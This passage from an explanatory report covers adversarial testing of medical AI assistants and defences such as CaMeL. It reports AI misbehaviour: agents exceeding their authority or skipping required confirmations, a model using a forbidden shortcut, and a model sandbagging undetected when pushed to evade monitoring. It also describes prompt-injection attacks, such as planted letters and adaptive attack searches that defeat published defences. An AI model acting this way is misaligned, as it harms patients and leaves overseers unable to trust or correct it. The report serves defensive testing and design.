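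The researchers also tested the six best models on HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health questions with marking criteria that doctors wrote. The attacker picked a criterion the model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and had one attempt to rewrite the question so the model would no longer meet it. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases on average. This result is stronger evidence than the exam result because the attacker had only one attempt and the task was closer to real use.

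The privacy test used 81 requests that would breach US or European privacy rules, such as sending a patient's details to the wrong person. The models complied 86% of the time without any attack, and 67% of the time when told to obey privacy law. When the researchers disguised the requests for the ten models that still had some resistance, average compliance rose to 91%. The most effective disguise was a superficial reminder to keep the information confidential, which seems to have made the models treat the request as acceptable.

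To test for bias, Pan and colleagues took 415 questions about patients, 304 of them adapted from an existing public dataset, and checked whether small alterations changed a model's answers. Changing the patient's identity, language or mood changed the answer about 24% of the time. Adding a sentence that appealed to a senior doctor's opinion, a recent case or a similar influence changed it 81% of the time. But they counted any change as bias, and many of the questions had no agreed correct answer, so some of the changes may have been harmless or improvements.

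The hallucination test used 131 unchanged prompts from the collection by Chang and colleagues, all of which had already made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce false information. The models in the study hallucinated in response to 74% of them. The rate for ordinary medical questions is presumably much lower, since the researchers chose prompts that had caused errors before. The newest model in the study dates from June 2025, so current models may do better on all four tests.

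### What each method finds

| | Experts | Fixed scenarios | Automated attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they found | Letters that disclosed a diagnosis, and false readings of scans | Complete failures by models with high averages | Correct answers that became wrong after rewriting |
| Main strength | They notice failures that nobody planned to look for | Every version gets the same test | They adapt to the model in front of them |
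| Main weakness | They can make few attempts, and coverage depends on who takes part | Developers can prepare for the questions | They find only what their tools and judge can recognise |

The three headline results measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Chang and colleagues counted inappropriate responses to difficult questions, Feier and colleagues averaged marks, and Pan and colleagues counted questions on which a persistent attacker eventually succeeded. The same model could get 20%, 0.95 and 94% on these measures without contradiction.

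The hospital can combine the methods, much as Pan and colleagues did when they reused the experts' prompts. Its pharmacists and security staff could spend a few days looking for attacks that work on the refill assistant, save these as a fixed set, and use an automated attacker to produce variations. The automated part needn't cost much. Pan and colleagues' figures add up to $33 to $42 in model fees to test one model on all four subjects, not counting the time doctors spent checking the results.

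### Who decides whether an attack worked

For the assistant's main goal, a short program can judge the result by comparing each proposal in the test queue with the drug and dose that the invented patient should receive. The hospital doesn't need a language model or a doctor for this. Replies to patients are harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether the wording is dangerous, and an automated attacker can produce thousands of replies in a day.

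Testers therefore often use another language model as a judge. Pan and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with those of doctors.

| What the judge had to decide | Agreement with the doctors' verdict |
|---|---|
| Whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion | 189 of 197 (95.9%) |
| Whether an answer breached a patient's privacy | 186 of 200 (93.0%) |
| Whether an answer contained a hallucination | 81.9% of 260 |

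The two doctors who reviewed the privacy answers disagreed on only 4 of 200. Using another company's model as the judge made little difference for privacy, but for hallucinations, a judge built from Claude models agreed with doctors much less than one built from OpenAI's models did.

A judge can miss bad answers, which lowers the reported rate of bad answers, or flag good ones, which raises it. Let t be the true share of bad answers. The judge's sensitivity is the share of bad answers it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of good answers it flags.

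reported rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × false alarm rate

The hallucination judge caught 83.2% of the bad answers, and its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 19.4% of the good ones. On average, it flagged about 66.6% of the 15 models' answers. Rearranging the equation, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, gives an estimate of the true rate:

t = (0.666 − 0.194) / (0.832 − 0.194) ≈ 74%

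This matches the 74% that Pan and colleagues report, so their headline figure is higher than the share the judge flagged. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes on new answers as often as it did in the trial. It may raise more false alarms on new answers, because the good answers in the trial were near-ideal and had been checked by doctors, while a real model's correct answers may be clumsier. If the false alarm rate were 40%, the corrected figure would be about 62%.

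The same judge may be good enough to show that a bad model is bad, but it would be almost useless for measuring improvement in a fairly safe assistant. If 2% of the refill assistant's replies were dangerous, the judge would flag 20.7% of them all, and nearly all its warnings would be false. After a repair that halved the true rate to 1%, it would flag 20.0%, and the hospital might conclude that the repair had done nothing.

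Missed failures are harder to notice. In the study by Feier and colleagues, clinicians checked the GPT-5 judge's scores for only about 10% of the answers. They found that the judge scored sympathetic replies too highly when they left out an urgent step. Most of the clinicians' corrections involved dangerous situations, such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts.

The hospital's clinicians should therefore read the replies that the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed. Suppose the judge passes 950 of 1,000 replies, and clinicians find 2 dangerous ones in a random sample of 100 that passed. The judge then probably passed about 19 dangerous replies in total, all of which the clinicians would have missed if they had read only the 50 it flagged.

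### Severity, repair and retesting

The hospital should grade how much harm each successful attack could do. A double dose of insulin should carry more weight than an allergy tablet that arrives a week early, though both count as wrong proposals. Two clinicians can grade each result independently, without knowing whether it came before or after a repair, and a third can settle disagreements. The hospital can then report the clinical harm event rate alongside the attack success rate.

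Developers should save everything the assistant did during an attack, including which documents it fetched and which commands it sent to tools, so that they can find where a failure began and repair it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates and evaluates test scenarios for agents, traced 170 unsafe runs back to the first unsafe decision or command. That decision or command came within the agent's first two turns in 93 runs. In 79 runs, the agent had exceeded its authority or skipped a required confirmation. Someone who read only the final message might try to fix its wording and miss that the agent had acted without approval.

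After a repair, the hospital should rerun the successful attacks, along with new versions that the developers haven't seen. Suppose 24 of 200 attacks worked before the repair, and afterwards 2 of the same 200 work, but so do 12 of 100 new versions. The success rate on the new versions is 12%, the same as the original rate before the repair, so the developers have blocked particular wordings without removing the weakness. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could learn to resist their rewriting methods in the same way.

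The hospital also has to repeat the tests that the assistant passed, since a change can cause new failures. In the study by Chang and colleagues, 81 of the 376 prompts (21.5%) produced an appropriate answer from GPT-3.5 but an inappropriate one from a newer model. The researchers ran each prompt only once per model, so chance may explain some of these reversals, but they are too common to ignore when a supplier offers an upgrade. The retest should also include ordinary refill requests, because an assistant that refused every request would resist every attack but would also deny patients the tablets they need.

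### Testing the whole application

Chang, Balazadeh, Feier, Pan and their colleagues tested models or general chatbots, not a hospital application with its own records and tools. Their results can help the hospital choose a model, but the finished assistant could be safer or more dangerous than the model it uses.

An application could be safer than its model alone because its other parts may stop a bad answer. If the model proposes a wrong dose in 30% of attacks and the program that checks the medication list blocks 90% of those proposals, only 3% of attacks put a wrong dose in the queue, whereas testing the model alone would find a failure rate of 30%.

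An application could be more dangerous than the model it uses because some failures have little to do with the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe how one patient's details could enter another's conversation if the software doesn't clear its memory between sessions. They also describe an insider who changes the orchestrator's settings so that it skips allergy screening before a treatment. The model might pass every medical test and still give dangerous advice because it received the wrong patient's history or its input left out the allergy.

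Testers therefore need to attack through the same routes as a real attacker. For the planted letter, this means giving a paper copy to the clerk who scans outside letters rather than pasting the text into the model's input. Scanning might lose the white type, or the search software might never fetch the letter. The software might also copy the letter into a summary without naming its source, which would make the text look more trustworthy than the original.

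Testing the whole application is slower, and when an attack fails, it can be hard to tell which part stopped it. The hospital can also test the parts separately, for example by switching off the output filter in the test copy to see how often the model fails without it. If the model fails often and the filter catches nearly everything, the assistant depends heavily on that filter, and the testers should attack it next. Testing only some of the parts may not show whether the whole application is secure. For example, Mindgard's test of Doctronic's public chatbot did not establish whether the renewal software was vulnerable.

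### Keeping the test away from real patients

An adversarial test contains real attacks, so a mistake in setting it up can harm people outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organisations. A hospital's test would probably involve less capable attackers, but a similar mistake could send a false prescription to a pharmacy or leave a planted letter in a real patient's record, where it would become a genuine attack.

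The hospital should run the test on a separate copy of the assistant with invented patients. The copy needs its own passwords, because an agent that holds a live password may be able to reach the live system. Its tools should connect to substitutes, such as a queue that no nurse works from and a pharmacy address that discards whatever it receives. The network should block all other outgoing connections. Telling the assistant or the automated attacker to stay inside the test is not enough, because the test is meant to find out when models ignore instructions.

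Separation makes the test less realistic. Invented records are often tidier than real ones, and a substitute pharmacy may accept an order that a real one would question. The hospital can give its invented notes the abbreviations, repetition and clutter of real ones, as Chang and colleagues did.

Before the first attack, someone should try to contact an outside address that the hospital controls and confirm that nothing arrives. One person should have the authority to stop the test at any time, and automated attackers should have a time limit. When the test ends, the hospital should delete the planted letters from the test records, the search index and the assistant's memory. It should also restrict access to the list of successful attacks, at least until it has fixed the weaknesses they exploit.

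## What can a test establish, and what can it not?

If one of the hospital's planted letters puts a wrong dose in the test queue, that proves the version tested has a weakness, even if the other letters do no harm. If none of the letters works, the hospital has learned much less, because the testers may have tried the wrong letters or stopped too soon.

When an attack succeeds, the testers should report how often the letter works over repeated runs, for example 7 out of 20, and confirm that the attacker would have got what they wanted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker that earned high scores by repeating a string many times, which made the tested model likely to echo it. These scores were weak evidence about the model's security, so the researchers checked all their attacks by hand.

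A confirmed success also applies only to the version tested. Lee and colleagues succeeded in 102 of 108 attempts, which shows that three small models were vulnerable in 2025, but the hospital may be buying a different model.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the testers draw 300 attack letters at random from a large collection, and none of them works. If each letter independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n letters all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with this result, set that chance to 5%:

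(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. The medication assistant in the earlier example faces 1,000 attacks a year, so a 1% rate would mean ten wrong proposals a year for the nurse to catch. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the testers would need 3,000 attempts without a success.

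The rule of three gives a slightly smaller upper limit than the exact intervals used earlier for the medical benchmarks. For 64 attempts, it gives 4.7% instead of 5.6%, because it leaves a 5% chance of error at one end, while the exact intervals leave 2.5% at each end.

Testers can easily overstate n. If they run 30 letters ten times each, they have 300 results, but a letter's wording may largely determine whether it works. In that case, n is effectively 30 and the limit is 10%.

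*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test with this structure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a setting that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well this setting resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% based on the 720 runs, or 4.2% based on the 72 scenarios.

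Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for that setting, and it succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. This result is consistent with the rule of three, because the 4.2% limit applies only to scenarios like the 72 that the firm chose, and Rehberger was looking for a scenario that those 72 didn't cover.

### Many attempts at the same target

The same reasoning shows what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

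1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A patient who can send 100 adversarial messages in an evening is therefore more likely than not to make at least one attack succeed against an assistant that resists 99% of them.

This formula is exact only if every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts don't affect one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a model from late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the formula would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

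The likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. In an extreme case, an attacker might have 20 goals and achieve one of them on every attempt but never achieve the other 19. The average success rate would then be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a thousand. That average would not reassure the hospital if the goal the attacker always achieves is a double dose of insulin, so the test report should list results for each drug as well as the average.

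Attackers who search for the worst input can also do better than the formulas predict, because they both treat inputs as random draws. If one letter in 10,000 always works, 300 random letters have only a 3% chance of including one that works, but an attacker who sees which letters nearly work and improves them might find one much sooner.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences added instructions to the prompt. Others trained the model on known attacks, screened its inputs with a detector, or used a secret check to see whether something had diverted the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks or an automated attacker that wasn't designed for that defence.

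The researchers used adaptive attacks instead. Their software proposed text, scored its effect on the defended system, kept the most promising versions and used them to write new ones. For the defences against injection into agents, a language model wrote the new versions and a second model scored them from 1 to 10. This search could try up to 800 versions in each of 80 simulated office scenarios. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

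These are some results for the office scenarios. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injection.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
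| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The median excludes scenarios in which the search never succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini without a defence, applying the rule of three to zero successes in 80 scenarios would give an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate, yet the search succeeded in 75% of those scenarios.

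The detector PIGuard was among the more resistant defences. But Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its legitimate tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it, so part of that resistance came from blocking useful work.

An early result can also mislead. The attacking model's first proposals all failed against Data Sentinel, a defence that uses a secret check. The model then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them. A tester who had stopped during the first stage would have reported that the defence held.

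Knowing how a defence works helps the attacker too. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% of the time with a full description. The hospital should therefore give its testers the details of the output filter as well as the system prompt.

People did better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

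The 71% and 89% figures may not be good forecasts of real attacks, because real attackers may rarely be this persistent or well informed. The search received feedback after every try, including a detector's confidence score, which the outsider with the planted letter usually wouldn't get. Nasr and colleagues also say that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attackers. But the hospital can't assume that the outsider's letter is untested, since he may have tried it on a similar product.

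How much a failed attack should reassure the hospital depends on whether the testers would have found a weakness if there was one. Let W be the hospital's estimate, before testing, of the chance that a practical attack exists, and d the chance that its testers would find one. If they find nothing, the estimate should become:

W(1 − d) / (1 − Wd)

Suppose W, the probability before testing that the assistant has a weakness, is 80%. If a fixed list of tests with a 10% chance of revealing an existing weakness finds nothing, the estimate falls only to 78%, which is hardly worth the effort. If a determined team with a 90% chance finds nothing, it falls to 29%. Nobody knows this chance of detection, d, exactly, but the hospital can get a rough idea by deliberately weakening a copy of the assistant and seeing whether the testers notice.

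Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. An engineer can check such a defence by examining how the software is built, so confidence in it doesn't depend on how many attacks someone tried.

### A month of public attacks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of a successful attack. Automated judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and people at the UK AI Security Institute could review appeals. In one successful attack, a user got an assistant to look up another patient's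 medical records and disclose them.

The same competition produces very different success rates depending on what one counts, and a supplier could truthfully advertise any of them. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which roughly 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The rate per user session was 12.7%. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of harmful behaviour it was tested on, so the rate per combination of model and behaviour was 100%.

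Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, whereas direct attacks succeeded more often in the *MPIB* medical benchmark. The tasks differed, so neither result shows whether a planted letter or a patient's message is the greater threat to the refill assistant.

Zou and colleagues then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Models broke the rules in 20–60% of scenarios after one attempt, and most did so in nearly all scenarios after ten. These rates are much higher than for a typical attempt because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition, and those that beat the most resistant models tended to work on the others. This supports the worry that an outsider could practise on other models first.

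By 2026, the same collection was too easy for some models. TechFeed reports that Anthropic stopped using it because its Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored too close to perfect on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further progress. Developers deserve some credit for this, but resistance to known attacks is weaker evidence about how a model will handle new ones.

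### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only whether each message caused a failure doesn't show how likely the message is to cause one. A message that gets a safe answer in one run may still get a dangerous answer in 1 run out of 500. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the message's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures in a much larger set of messages than they tested.

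If 100,000 messages each have a 0.003% chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is about 95%, even though no single message looks risky. More often, a few messages account for most of the risk, so the researchers study how the highest probability for any one message grows with the number of messages.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one message in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the hospital runs each of 1,000 ordinary messages many times and finds that one message in 100 has more than a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong dose, and one in 1,000 has more than a 1% chance.

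| Messages (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

The last two rows are forecasts, in which each value of −log₁₀ Q(n) is two-thirds of the one above it. After testing only 1,000 messages, the hospital would expect the worst of 100,000 to cause a wrong dose about 13% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit their forecasts to the ten riskiest messages in a test, which is more reliable than using two points.

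To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used small samples of these requests to forecast the worst request in a much larger sample. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

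A tenfold error could make a true rate of 0.5% appear as 5%, which might delay a release for no reason, or as 0.05%, which might let a dangerous product through. Testing can also require a lot of computation. The researchers mostly measured how likely the models were to produce one particular harmful answer, which takes a single calculation. In a smaller experiment that looked for any useful instructions, they needed 100 to 500 answers to each request.

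Jones and colleagues also drew the larger sample from the same source as the small one. They didn't study attackers who change their requests in response to the model, or users who start asking about new things. Their method is therefore better suited to estimating how often the hospital's ordinary patients will run into a rare failure than to predicting what a determined attacker can do.

### What developers reported in 2026

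System cards, or model cards, describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Developers have only recently begun to use them to show how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, did this, whereas OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April, gave a single score on known attacks. Google's cards for Gemini 3 models gave no injection results.

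OpenAI's newer card, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), does include repeated attempts. Both this card and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 give results on tests from Gray Swan, a security company, that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results.

| Model | Whose card | Success within 15 attempts |
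|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |

The rates with a single attempt were 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. A buyer who saw only these figures might think the risk from either model was negligible.

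GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because the companies used different sets of attacks, 1,130 in Anthropic's card (by TechFeed's account) and 1,810 in OpenAI's. Its rate was 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 2.0%. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion on Anthropic's set, it would be about 6.3%, so Claude Opus 5 is probably more resistant on this kind of test. Both companies' newest models did much better than the ones before them.

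OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's own automated test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't conflict with the 8.5%, because the 99.79% is the share of individual attacks resisted, while the 8.5% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

A finding of zero successful attacks in these documents needs the same care as one from the hospital's testers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the attack success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

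Gray Swan has since published its own comparison, which it says it funds and controls independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Hospitals may like that because patients' records needn't leave the building, but a hospital that chose either model would have to rely much more on the rest of the application.

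### When the product differs from what was tested

A supplier's update can make a model less secure even if it improves the model in other ways. As the blog cozypet points out, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was less resistant to injection than Opus 4.7 in its tests without safeguards. Published figures can also mix versions. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

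If the hospital repeats only 30 of the original 300 attempts after an update, it could learn that something has gone badly wrong, but it couldn't confirm that the 1% limit on the failure rate still holds. A new version that fails on 1% of attacks has only a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 attempts.

The tested model may also have different instructions or safeguards from the one that patients use. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than when developers used it directly without a system prompt. A hospital that connects to the model directly can't assume that the claude.ai result applies. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so those results may understate the finished product's resistance to jailbreaks. In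 Utah, the two sides disagreed about whether the chatbot that Mindgard tested was the right system.

Testers can also make mistakes in the setup. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

Test results on one kind of task may be poor predictors of results on another. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered that to 57.1%. A hospital that read only the programming result would underestimate the risk of an assistant that operates a records system through its screen.

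Long tasks may give attackers further openings. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks on complex office work succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, and that no other known benchmark has achieved this. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's tracker, in which 2.5% of attacks on that model succeeded within 15 attempts.

Languages raise the same problem. Suppose 270 of the hospital's 300 attack letters are in English and 30 are in Spanish, and none works. The limit is 1% for that mixture but 10% for Spanish alone, and the test provides no direct evidence about Polish. Nasr and colleagues included several languages among the disguises in their automated search, but they don't report how well each one worked. A hospital with many Polish-speaking patients should write some of its attacks in Polish.

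### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The hospital's invented patients might reveal the test if they all have tidy histories and were born on the first of the month.

Suppose the model recognises the test in a share r of runs. Let u be its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test, and v its failure rate when it does. The hospital will measure:

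r × v + (1 − r) × u

If the model recognises 80% of the tests as tests and never fails those, but fails 5% of the time otherwise, the hospital will measure a failure rate of 1%. The rate with real patients would be 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

Testers can look for the problem by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. OpenAI searches Astra's reasoning for passages about being graded or monitored, and separately for cases where the model acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the test. These searches catch only what the model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitoring. The second finding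 doesn't establish that Astra does this in ordinary tests.

More realistic tests may help find problems that narrow ones miss. In one of OpenAI's narrower tests, Astra faced very hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. The company also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, where Astra sometimes exceeded its authority, for example by using privileged access without clear approval. These failures involved no attacker, and the simulation covered more kinds of work, so evaluation awareness needn't explain the difference.

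The hospital could do something similar by running the assistant on copies of real refill requests, with privacy protections and no connection to the nurse's queue. It could then plant letters in some of those records and compare the results with those from its invented patients. A large difference would suggest that tests on invented patients don't predict well how the assistant handles real records, perhaps because the model recognised the patients as invented or because real records are harder to read.

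### What the hospital can claim

| Claim about the refill assistant | Can a test support it? | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| This letter can put a wrong dose in the queue | Yes | The testers repeated the attack on a recorded version and checked the result |
| The repaired version resists these 24 attacks more often than the old one | Yes | The hospital ran the same attacks many times on both versions, with the same settings and judge |
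| Fewer than 1% of attacks like these will succeed | Under stated assumptions | No successes in at least 300 independent attempts, drawn from the same kinds of attack that the assistant will face |
| Ordinary patients will rarely trigger a dangerous answer | Under stated assumptions | The test messages resemble real ones, and the model doesn't treat them differently |
| A skilled attacker would need weeks to succeed | Under stated assumptions | The testers were at least as skilled, informed and persistent as the attacker |
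| The assistant is still as secure after an update | Only after a new test | The hospital repeats enough of the original attacks and adds new ones |
| The assistant is secure because its model scored well elsewhere | No | The hospital's records, tools, instructions and filters weren't part of that test |
| The model has no hidden trigger | No | Testers are very unlikely to guess a secret phrase |
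| No attacker can ever make the model propose a wrong dose | No | Testers can't try every possible input |

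## What protects users when the model can be fooled?

No test can show that the refill assistant's model will never propose a wrong dose, so the hospital should design the assistant on the assumption that the model sometimes will. One way is to imagine that an attacker writes everything the model produces and ask what the worst result would be. If the attacker could get a prescription for an overdose sent to a pharmacy, the hospital has given the model too much power.

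### What the hospital can build around the model

When a patient asks about her tablets, the orchestrator should check who is logged in before it fetches anything, and then search only her records. The model can't disclose a record it never received. Telling it to keep other patients' details private is a much weaker protection, because text planted in a letter might override the instruction. In the original version of the report-writing program that Kearns tested, all users shared one conversation, so one user's injected text could bring up another patient's report. In his redesign, each request starts with an empty conversation and each agent sees only the data its task needs. No attack on the new version disclosed a patient's record.

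Least privilege also applies to tools. The refill tool can already only propose refills, but it should also be limited to the patient who is logged in. If the software takes the patient's identity from the login, the model cannot specify a different patient.

An ordinary program should enforce the rules on drugs and doses, as Doctronic says its fixed drug list does in Utah. The hospital could go further and have the model pick an entry from the patient's medication list. The program would then copy the drug and dose from that entry, so the model would never write a dose. This works only if the list is right, so the hospital should let only a clinician's order change it.

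Letters from outside are harder to handle because the assistant has to read them. A copy of the model with no tools could read each letter and answer a fixed question, such as whether the letter mentions swelling. Willison describes a similar design for searching files, in which a separate agent reads each file and may report only whether it is relevant. A line planted in a letter could make the copy's answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry instructions to the part of the assistant that uses tools.

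A person should approve any action with serious consequences. Goh and colleagues give the example of a discharge assistant that drafts instructions and prepares medication changes, but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or places a referral.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) mapped attacks on a healthcare assistant and found that many different attacks pass through the same few points, such as the login, the orchestrator and the connections to tools. A control at one of these points can stop even an unforeseen attack if the attack has to pass through that point.

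### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turns several of these ideas into a general design for agents called CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

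Suppose the patient writes, "Renew my blood pressure tablets and tell me what the cardiologist's letter said about them." The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which would do the following:

1. Fetch the patient's medication list.
2. Fetch the cardiologist's letter.
3. Ask the quarantined model which entry on the list is for blood pressure.
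4. Ask the quarantined model what the letter says about that drug.
5. Propose a refill of the entry from step 3.
6. Show the patient the answer from step 4.

Separate software, called an interpreter, then runs the program. A line planted in the letter reaches only the quarantined model in step 4. The line can distort the summary the patient sees in step 6, but it can't add a step or change the refill in step 5.

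Using two models isn't enough if the plan needs a value from the untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw in his proposal. Their example is an assistant that looks up Bob's address in meeting notes and sends him a document. An attacker who can edit the notes can change the address, though not the plan. The same thing could happen in the hospital if the patient asked for "the dose the cardiologist recommended".

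CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from a tagged value inherits its tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or denies the call. The hospital's policy might let the refill tool accept a dose only from a clinician's order. A dose from the letter would fail the check, whether the cardiologist or an attacker wrote it, and the request would go to the nurse.

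CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is a problem for a hospital whose patients may be attackers. If a patient types a false claim, it goes directly to the model that writes the plan. The policy would still stop her from renewing a drug that isn't on her medication list. Since refills all follow much the same steps, the hospital could also write the plan for them itself and treat her message as untrusted data.

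Another limit is that CaMeL's policies decide whether each action may happen, so they can't easily require that something eventually happens. For example, the plan might alert a nurse only if the quarantined model classifies a message as urgent, and planted text could change that classification. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition that examines the whole plan before it runs. The hospital could use it to reject any plan in which the patient's message might never reach a nurse.

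### CaMeL's security and its cost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads.

| Who tested it | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models, no policies | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | Success rate 21.6 percentage points lower, on a separate benchmark of industrial tasks |
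| *SecureClaw*, adapted version of CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 completed |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies on | None | About half as many completed as with policies off |

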